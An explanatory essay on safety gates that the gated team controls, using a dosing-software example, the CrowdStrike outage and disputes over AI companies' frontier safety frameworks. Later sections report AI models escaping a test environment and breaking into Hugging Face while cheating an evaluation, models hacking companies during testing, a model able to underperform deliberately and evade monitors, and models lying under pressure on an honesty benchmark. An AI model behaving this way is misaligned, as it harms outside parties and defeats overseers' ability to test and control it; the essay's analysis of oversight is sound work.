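# Safety gates that the gated team can clear itself, and how they erode

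## What a self-cleared gate is and why organisations use them

A safety gate is a required step whose outcome can stop, delay or change a release or an operation. Pilots work through one before take-off, drug companies before they sell a medicine, and software companies before they ship an update. The gated team is the people whose work must pass and who want to proceed. A gate is self-cleared if that team, or managers who share its goals, controls at least one part of the gate that decides the outcome. The gated team often runs the gate itself. For example, the engineers who wrote a software update may decide whether it needs a review, choose the tests or sign the form.

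Most software passes through a self-cleared gate before release, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems use such gates to decide whether a new model is safe to release. Some of these gates stop bad releases and others have become a formality, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which are which.

### The six parts of a gate

A gate has a trigger, a pass mark, evidence, a sign-off, a waiver and a record, even if nobody has written them down. An invented example shows how the gated team is involved in each. A company makes software that hospital nurses use to calculate infusion doses. Six of its engineers have rewritten the code that converts between units, and a large hospital expects the new version by the end of the month.

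The trigger is the rule for which changes must go through the gate. At this company, "major changes to dosing logic" need a safety review, and the engineers decide what counts as major when they fill in the form. Their new code should give the same doses as the old code, only faster, so the lead engineer could honestly call the change minor. Nobody outside the team reads the forms for minor changes.

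The pass mark is the criterion for passing. Here, every test must pass and no defect of the highest severity may remain open. The engineers grade the defects themselves, which makes this criterion less strict than it looks. They find that the new code rounds some children's doses differently, by less than two per cent. Severity one would block the release. They settle on severity two, which would not, and they may well be right.

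The engineers gather evidence by running 400 prescriptions from last year's files through the new code. Eleven of the prescriptions are for children. Three tests fail. Two of these pass on a second run, and the team blames an unreliable test server.

The sign-off is a recorded decision by a named person or body that the release has passed. The product manager who gives it has promised the hospital a date, and he knows about the tests only from the engineers' two-page summary. He can refuse, but he would need a reason, and the summary doesn't contain one.

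One test still fails, so the release needs a waiver, which is permission to proceed without meeting the pass mark. The manager can grant it if the engineers write down a reason and a date for the fix, which they do. The date passes in the next quarter and nobody revisits the waiver.

The remaining record is a form with every box filled, the summary, and the waiver in an attachment. The engineers wrote nearly all of it. An auditor who opens the file a year later will find it complete, because the form had no box for the children's prescriptions that the engineers did not test.

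Nobody in this story lied, and a reasonable colleague could defend each choice on its own. But the gate works only if every part of it does, so strength in one part does not make up for weakness in another. Hiring an excellent outside laboratory to run the tests would have made no difference if the lead engineer had called the change minor, or if the manager had waived whatever the laboratory found.

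### How far the checker stands from the doer

Independence is the degree to which a checker's pay, career and information do not depend on the gated team. A developer testing her own code is the least independent. She knows the code better than anyone, but she has the same blind spots she had when writing it. A colleague on the same team sees the code fresh but shares her deadline, and she will be reviewing his work next week. A safety department elsewhere in the company has its own manager and perhaps its own budget, though its staff are paid from the same revenue and the same chief executive can overrule them. An outside firm has other clients, but the company it checks pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Inspectors from a public authority do not depend on the company for pay or promotion, although the company wrote most of what they read.

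So as reviewers become more distant from the team, the pressure on them falls fairly quickly, but their dependence on others for information hardly changes. Some recent arrangements try to reduce this dependence by having outsiders work on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess the AI company's models and safeguards from an on-site environment. The protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods to loosen financial and career ties, but OpenAI still controls the assessors' access.

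A single gate can also involve people at more than one of these distances. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, outside evaluators test a model's dangerous capabilities if OpenAI judges that the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Outsiders may therefore provide some of the evidence, but the company decides whether to involve them.

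### The case for letting the team check itself, and the case against

The best argument for self-clearing is that the team knows its own work better than outsiders do. The six engineers know which lines of the unit conversion are fragile, and someone new would need weeks to learn this. For AI models, part of the advantage is that the developer can run tests that someone with an ordinary customer account cannot. OpenAI, for example, estimates what a determined attacker could get out of a model by testing a version that rarely refuses requests, at its most capable settings and with the best supporting software the company has.

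Outsiders are also slow and scarce. A company that updates its software several times a day cannot wait two weeks for an inspector each time, and a rule that made it wait would probably push it towards fewer, larger and riskier updates. OpenAI cited the increasing pace of its releases as a reason to rely on automated tests, with slower expert studies from time to time to check them. Engineers may also take less responsibility for finding their mistakes if they know that someone else will catch them later.

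The cost of stopping, however, falls on the team. Suppose a delay would cost *C* and prevent a harm of size *H* that the release would otherwise cause with probability *p*. The delay is worthwhile for everyone together when *pH* is greater than *C*. But if the team bears the whole cost of the delay and only a share *s* of the harm, it gains by stopping only when *psH* is greater than *C*, which means the harm has to be 1/*s* times as likely. For example, if the delay costs £50,000 and the harm would come to £10 million, stopping is worthwhile for everyone together once the risk exceeds 0.5 per cent, but a team that would bear a tenth of the harm gains only once the risk exceeds 5 per cent.

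Most engineers would be horrified to hurt a patient, and lawsuits and lost customers also raise *s*. But the team also estimates *p*, and people who want to proceed have a strong incentive to guess low, even without noticing. By the same calculation, an outside inspector who loses nothing from a delay but takes the blame for any accident will tend to stop releases that should go ahead.

Stopping work at a gate can be expensive and delay research. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also said that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that the new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing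 power as the work being monitored. OpenAI paused despite these burdens, but it did so just after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after early signs that its coming model Astra might be able to mount very serious cyberattacks. A team with no recent incidents or warning signs has much less reason to accept the same expense and delay.

### Constraining gates and ritual gates

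A constraining gate changes what an organisation releases, when, or in what form. At a ritual gate, people carry out and record the steps, but the outcome would have been the same anyway. An organisation can tell them apart by asking whether anything would have shipped differently without the gate.

It can be hard to tell from the file whether a gate constrained a release. If the dosing engineers had fixed the rounding of children's doses beforehand because they expected a reviewer to ask about it, the gate would have constrained the release, but the file would show only a clean pass. A gate can also constrain releases without being useful. For example, a gate that holds up every update for a week over a missing signature may catch no faults.

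"Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, offers an influential explanation of why an organisation would keep a gate that does nothing. They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal procedures because society regards those procedures as the mark of a properly run organisation. Adopting them brings legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not they help with the work. Eventually the procedures get in the way of the work, and managers resort to what they called decoupling: they keep up the formal procedure for outsiders to see but let the actual work proceed separately. They avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and everyone assumes in good faith that everyone else is doing the job properly. In their example, hospitals treat patients but do not have to show that they cure them. The paper is theoretical and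 does not test its argument. Its argument fits best where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. A team whose software goes wrong once in a million doses may hear nothing for years, whereas a factory that makes bad bolts soon hears about it.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, applied this idea to auditing. *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors could not watch the work, so they checked the systems meant to control it. They might check, for example, that a hospital had a procedure for reviewing quality and kept the papers to prove it. Organisations learned to produce the papers. Power saw two ways for this to go wrong. One is decoupling, in which a small compliance office deals with the auditors while everybody else carries on as before. The other is colonisation, in which the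 audit's measures take over and people start to do whatever leaves a good record. I think colonisation is more worrying for safety gates, because engineers lose time for finding faults when they have to produce presentable evidence.

### Three settings

Evidence on how these gates behave comes mainly from three areas, of which software release is the most familiar. Before new code reaches users, it may need approval from a board, review by a colleague, or a pass on automated tests. Some teams release a few times a year and others many times a day, which gives researchers many passes and failures to compare.

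Safety cases come from industries where accidents are rare but severe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular context. A case for a drilling platform in one sea therefore doesn't cover the same platform in another. British offshore operators have had to write safety cases since the early 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and a public regulator must accept them. Makers of health software in England also write them, under a clinical safety officer they appoint themselves. In both industries, the party that wants to operate or sell the system writes the argument. AI companies have begun to borrow the form. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that structured safety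 documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so OpenAI does not yet claim to have them.

The newest setting is the frontier safety framework, an AI company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in the most advanced ("frontier") models to tests, safeguards and release decisions. Much of the push came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, agreed to voluntary commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each organisation promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if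 it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

The promise is strong, but the signatories kept control of most of the gate. They set the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and they may go ahead if "they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. By December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had scored the frameworks of twelve developers, and lawmakers had started to use such frameworks as a point of reference.

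OpenAI's framework shows all six parts in one document.

| Part | At OpenAI, under the framework of April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not cover; an internal Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases |
| Pass mark | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, once a model reaches the threshold OpenAI calls High |
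| Evidence | Automated tests, deeper studies where the group asks for them, and reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Sign-off | The group recommends and company leadership decides |
| Waiver | OpenAI may adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones, on three conditions: no meaningful rise in overall risk, a public acknowledgement, and safeguards that stay stronger than the rival's |
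| Record | Internal documentation of the group's decisions and reasoning, plus published results that OpenAI may redact |

Severe harm here means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches one of the High thresholds if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021. The next level up is Critical, where OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company placed a model at that level for the first time in September 2026, when it rated Astra Critical for its cyberattack skills. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework.

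The public learns the result mainly from the system card, which a company publishes with a model to report its safety tests and explain why it released the model. Like the engineers' two-page summary, the card is the gated side's own account.

The other companies' policies follow the same general plan. Anthropic's dates from September 2023, before Seoul. Its current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since July 2026 and follows a substantial rewrite that February. It centres on published risk reports and has a section on external review. Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul announcement. The April 2026 version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets out protocols for severe risks from highly capable models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page says the company involves outside parties "where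 required or appropriate". A critical reading, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the framework's higher security standard but found that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. xAI, which develops the Grok models, published a draft in February 2025 and a fuller Risk Management Framework that August.

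## Deciding whether the gate applies

A team can avoid a strict gate without breaking any rule by describing its work as something the gate does not cover. The dosing engineers could call their change minor. Teams also call changes routine, because similar ones have gone out many times without trouble, or urgent, because users need them before a review could finish. They may call a system internal because no customer will touch it, or say a product is not really new because an earlier version already passed.

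These descriptions are often true, and organisations have good reason to allow for them. A company that sent every spelling correction through a full safety review would have little reviewing time left for dosing code. But the team usually picks the description before anyone has tested the change, so it decides how much evidence to gather when it knows least about the change. A wrong choice is also hard to spot afterwards, because an exempted change may leave only a ticked box, with no failed test for anyone to explain.

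### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, watches customers' computers for attacks. Its sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update crashed more than 8 million Windows systems, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike had two ways to change what its sensor did, and only one had a strict gate. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that new sensor code went through automated and manual tests, then to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates called Rapid Response Content tell the sensor what behaviour to look for. A program called the Content Validator checked these updates, and CrowdStrike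 then sent them out from the cloud without a staged rollout.

CrowdStrike treated these updates differently from code because attackers change their methods quickly and the updates were "configuration data", "not code or a kernel driver". That description was accurate, but the sensor's code read the files and acted on them, so a bad file could crash a computer just as bad code could.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new version of the sensor added a way to detect attacks on the channels that Windows programs use to communicate. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The tests did not expose the mismatch. CrowdStrike had chosen 12 automated test cases, and the test data always had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed the missing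 value.

The feature also passed a stress test on 5 March. CrowdStrike sent out the first update that used it the same day and three more in April, and all four worked. On 19 July it sent two more, one of which checked the 21st field for a specific value. The Content Validator passed that update because both the validator and the definition were written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many machines that had already crashed could not stay online long enough to receive the correction, and at first people had to repair them by hand.

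CrowdStrike said it had trusted the July updates because of the stress test in March, the Content Validator's checks and the success of earlier updates. But the stress test and the earlier updates involved other files, and the Content Validator had a fault. Outside certification also missed files written later, because CrowdStrike put each new sensor release through Microsoft's hardware certification programme with the latest content files at the time.

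Afterwards, CrowdStrike changed its procedures to test every new update of this kind individually, however well earlier ones had done. It also began releasing the updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines and waiting at each stage for signs of trouble, and gave customers more control over when and where to accept them. It corrected the number of fields, stopped the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and added tests that put a specific value in each field. It also hired two outside firms to review the code.

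The staged rollout would probably have done the most to limit the damage in July, because the first few machines would have crashed before the rest received the file. But it also leaves the last customers without an update's protection for longer, and the separate route was created to deliver updates quickly.

### When a new product counts as an old one

AI companies make a similar judgement when they decide that an earlier model's tests still cover an improved product. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard reasoning problems. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A dispute followed, which Gallagher described in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises.

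Google's framework called for evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any for Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model, although the timing alone does not prove it.

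The critics have a good case even if Google was right about the underlying model. The rule was about how much an update improved performance, and a score that more than doubles is hard to call immaterial. A reasoning score doesn't measure danger, and the older results may still have been a fair guide to the risks, but Google would have needed new tests to know. If it ran them, as it said it did, the gate may have worked without the public being able to see the results. Google did publish *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), but that document is about the update's scores on capability benchmarks.

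OpenAI faced a similar complaint the next month. On 5 March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version for the hardest tasks, but it published a system card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world at several tasks that matter for catastrophic risk, including biological research. They said they could find no public safety tests of it.

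They had found the problem by accident with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which also had no system card. They meant to run a set of biology questions on GPT-5.2 Thinking but ran it on GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake, at a cost of $6,000, and noticed that the scores were much higher.

OpenAI's framework covers "every frontier model" that the company plans to release externally, as well as incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI had already addressed whether a Pro version counts in earlier releases. Commenters on the post pointed out that the company had described GPT-5 Pro as the same model on a setting that uses more computing power to work on an answer in parallel, and had therefore treated the ordinary version's results as "strong proxies". The writers accepted that they had missed this, corrected the post, and said that Pro was highly unlikely to pose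 a catastrophic risk. They still wanted separate tests, because people use the whole system and not just the model inside it.

OpenAI's reading makes sense if tests of the ordinary version already show the most that Pro can do, which is why its framework calls for testing at the highest settings. But the gap in the biology scores suggests that the Pro setting can affect the results. OpenAI had already accepted this with GPT-5, when it tested Pro separately on biology because the ordinary version was close to the High threshold. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 System Card* (2026), published the month after the complaint, keeps the general rule and reports separate tests of Pro where OpenAI judged that the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks". That is a sensible rule, but it still leaves OpenAI to decide when Pro needs separate tests.

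### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated High for cybersecurity. The argument that followed was over one line of the company's framework.

For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The requirement has no further condition, but the column beside it describes the risk as models that could get around OpenAI's technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

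In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its wording on when safeguards were required was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require them only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, according to indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

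The Midas Project took the line literally and accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, reviewed the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the framework's 2025 revision, had also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

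The critics' reading fits the text better, because nothing in the requirement itself refers to autonomy. OpenAI's reading is still a plausible account of what the drafters intended, since they mentioned autonomy when they explained the risk.

The exemption was weak even on OpenAI's reading, because it depended on the model lacking an ability that the company could not measure well. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. Other results in the card were mixed. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI's own exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but the model failed every challenge in one outside firm's test of multi-stage attacks.

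OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a report on the safeguards in question. The monitoring checked the model's work only afterwards, so it could not prevent harm. The narrower reading therefore spared the company a requirement it was not ready to meet. That doesn't show bad faith, but it is a good reason to have someone else decide what a rule means, or at least to decide before a release depends on the answer.

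### A verbal exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

An older dispute at OpenAI was over who had said a review was unnecessary. OpenAI had a deployment safety board that reviewed new models. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by a Wall Street Journal reporter, describes a safety committee that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dispute, testified about the board under oath in a video deposition. The court saw the video in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

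Murati testified that Altman falsely told her that the legal department did not think a new model needed to go before the board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing the New Yorker. AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*, a weaker source, reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and that his account did not match Altman's. She sent the model through the board anyway.

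The trial did not settle whether she was right about Altman, because the jurors found that Musk had brought his claims too late (The American Lawyer, 2026). The press accounts don't quote any written rule on which models the board had to review, so it is impossible to say whether GPT-4 Turbo could properly have skipped review.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman had not told the directors.

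If Murati's account is right, the gate held because a senior executive doubted what the chief executive told her and checked it with its supposed source. A more junior manager might well have accepted it. A simple protection is to accept an exemption only in writing, from the person with the authority to grant it.

### Models that stay inside the company

Companies designed most of their AI safety gates for public release. This made sense when the main worry was that a customer would use a model to do harm, since employees are fewer and known to the company. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that its cybersecurity work had so far focused mainly on misuse. Its framework also covered some internal systems, including significant agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that were a substantial advance on earlier ones. But it required safeguards against misuse only before external deployment,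 and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the requirement for internal deployment.

Researchers also have a practical reason to run models inside the company with fewer protections. They cannot find out how good a model is at breaking into computers if it refuses to try or a filter blocks every attempt. But with fewer protections, the model might break into a real computer outside the test.

In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies that year during testing, without the safety monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported both admissions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models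 inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, though he did not name one.

These cases undermine the idea that an internal model is safe because the public has no access to it. An agent with tools and a way onto the internet can reach the public by itself, and a gate at release comes too late to prevent that.

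OpenAI moved part of its gate earlier when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists several new protections for developing and using such models internally, including "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". A model has to pass this evaluation before employees can use it. Until then, OpenAI had relied heavily on monitoring its models after employees started using them. OpenAI also began to monitor everything the models did internally, including their written reasoning.

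Under the new gate, keeping a model inside the company no longer exempts it from testing, which is a real change to the trigger. But OpenAI still runs the evaluation itself, and the overview doesn't specify what counts as passing. A model could also fool the test by deliberately doing badly. Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade its monitors, although the company found it better aligned overall than its predecessor.

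A check before internal use also comes after much of the training, during which a model may already be acting on computers. Later in September, OpenAI disclosed another escape by its agents and paused training for the second time in three months, Gioino reported. Training therefore needs separate controls.

### Triggers that leave little to argue about

A trigger is hardest to argue around when it depends on facts that the team cannot easily redescribe. Words such as "major", "material" and "significant" are open to argument, and the people arguing usually know which answer would let them ship. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that AI companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and a clear statement of who decides. Numerical thresholds are not enough on their own. xAI had a numerical limit on how often a model could lie, but it released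 a coding model that exceeded the limit, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to coding models.

AI developers could test every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Engineers can read the figure from their logs, and nobody has to judge whether the model seems new. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before. A training threshold would also miss GPT-5.4 Pro if its extra computing power goes into answering, as OpenAI said of earlier Pro versions. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous models but require testing many harmless ones, and a team just above it could cut its training run slightly to avoid the test.

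A fixed test date is even harder to dispute. A company could retest every model it uses, including internal ones, every three months, whether or not anyone thinks the model has changed. This would catch small updates that add up over time but each looked too minor to test. However, the company would also pay to retest models that had not changed, and a risky release could be in use for weeks before the next test. Fixed dates therefore work better as a backstop than as the only trigger.

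Companies could also tie the trigger to their own announcements, so that publishing new capability scores for a product would require publishing new safety results for it. This rule would have covered both Deep Think and GPT-5.4 Pro. Neither company could easily have argued that a product with capabilities worth advertising was too similar to earlier ones to need testing. However, a company could avoid the rule by publishing fewer scores, which would leave outsiders knowing less.

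The strictest rule is to allow no exemptions, as CrowdStrike now does when it tests each new update. How much work this adds depends on how long each check takes. Suppose the dosing company makes 300 changes a year and a safety review takes four hours. If its engineers chose which changes to send for review, they would send 20 and wrongly exempt two dangerous ones. Reviewing the other 280 takes 1,120 hours, or 560 hours for each dangerous change caught, assuming that the reviewers spot both. That much work is well justified to prevent a child's overdose, but not to prevent a misplaced button. The reviewers may also start to skim after a hundred harmless changes in a row. A rule without exemptions takes much less work if the check is an automated test that runs in a few minutes, provided that the test can detect the fault.

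## Setting the pass mark and changing it

The pass mark for a release may be a number, such as a maximum error rate, or a judgement, such as OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Outsiders can check a result against a number. But a team can improve a score without making the product much safer, and if the score still fails, the team can argue that the number was never meant for this kind of case. A judgement can take account of evidence that nobody foresaw, such as a new kind of attack. But it also lets people who want to release the product read weak evidence generously, and outsiders can rarely prove that they did.

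The people subject to a safety gate often set its pass mark and can change it later. Two AI companies have published enough documents for outsiders to follow this closely. xAI set a numerical limit in 2025, and Anthropic has revised its safety policy at least six times since 2023.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), published that February, left some of the numbers blank. For a test of practical virology skills, the threshold was "X% (e.g. 15%)", and xAI said it would set the real figures later. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, had two firm limits. A system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

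MASK is a public set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model lies under pressure. As xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) explains, testers first give the model an incentive to lie. They might, for example, have it speak for a company that wants to hide a fault. They then ask it separately what it believes and compare the answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Evasive answers therefore don't count as lies, nor do false answers when the model has no consistent belief.

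A limit of one half is lenient for a test of honesty, and xAI did not explain the choice in its framework. Its card for Grok 4 has the same date as the framework. Grok 4 scored 43 per cent, so xAI could meet the limit without improving on a model it already had.

Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) for a coding model that failed, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI wrote that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the results did "not currently pose serious concerns". Earlier in the same card, however, xAI had said it ran such tests on a coding model because people could also use it for general-purpose chat.

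There is a reasonable case for the exemption. xAI had run MASK without the coding software that most customers would use with the model, so the score may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. The model was also weaker than Grok 4 in every category of dangerous capability that xAI measured. But, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out, the framework made the limit a condition of deployment, with no exception for a model's purpose. Honesty matters in coding too, because a programmer may rely on a model's report that its code passed the tests. xAI in effect gave the model a waiver, but the card does not mention the limit, so readers had to compare the card with the framework to find this out. The critic also thought the score measured safety so poorly that even meeting the limit would have proved little.

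xAI's next models passed narrowly. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, lists 47 per cent for Grok 4 Fast. In November 2025 xAI reported 46 per cent for the version of Grok 4.1 that answers directly and 49 per cent for Grok 4.1 Thinking, which reasons first. One percentage point on MASK is ten questions. With 1,000 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a fresh set of similar questions could easily have put Grok 4.1 Thinking over the limit.

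These scores do not show that xAI tuned its models to the test. The company said it had trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and that the training made it lie less. But both versions lied more often than Grok 4, which the rule allowed as long as the rate stayed below one half. They also did worse on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken suggestion, for which xAI had set no limit. Grok 4 agreed 7 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for Grok 4.1 Thinking and 23 per cent for the other version.

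Companies can also change a MASK score fairly easily. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that telling models to "always be honest" improved honesty by about 12 per cent, although the models still lied in many cases. xAI instructs its models not to deceive, and it tested Grok 4.1 with the same standing instructions that it uses in the product, which is fair because users get the benefit. But a company whose model scored just over the limit might be able to pass by adding a sentence to the model's instructions.

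The limit on biology and chemistry also had a weakness: xAI had not specified the test conditions, so whether a model passed could depend on how it was tested. Grok 4.1's filter missed 3 per cent of direct requests for restricted biology, but 20 per cent when testers added text designed to trick it. The first figure is below the limit of 1 in 20, and the second is four times the limit. The model may still refuse a request that gets past the filter, so neither figure shows whether Grok 4.1 passed.

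xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept the MASK limit in December. By the following April, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company was using a modified version of the test. Then the limit disappeared. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force from 30 June, xAI proceeds only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", and the decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

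In some ways the new process is more thorough. xAI says it will estimate how likely and how severe each major risk is, leave a safety margin, and finish the assessment before a public release. But an outsider can no longer compare a score with a limit and see that a model failed, as the critic did with the coding model. xAI still tests honesty. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, issued under the company's newer name, lists a test called MASK-Rectified, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) notes a correction to its MASK results five days after the card's original date. Such changes may well fix real faults, but they make new models harder to compare with old ones.

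### Anthropic's if-then commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 with a different kind of pass mark. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make dangerous weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely for later. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the required safeguards were not ready. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces this passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

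The changelog at the back of Anthropic's policy gives the reasons for each revision. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced several numbers with judgements. The company dropped rules about using 1 per cent of computing power to draw out a model's full abilities and keeping a sixfold buffer below the danger level. It now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, rather than rely on tests fixed in advance. Full assessments could wait for six months of improvements to a model, up from three.

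Anthropic had practical reasons for this. The three-month schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing, and fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms. Requiring a positive case is also stricter in one respect, because a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous should fail. But Anthropic both wrote the case and decided whether it was good enough.

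In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, saying this added needless complexity.

The next revision came on 14 May 2025, shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. That level required it to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The requirement had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It argued that the weapons risk came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights anyway. However, a single thief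 could still give many people access to an unguarded model by publishing the weights.

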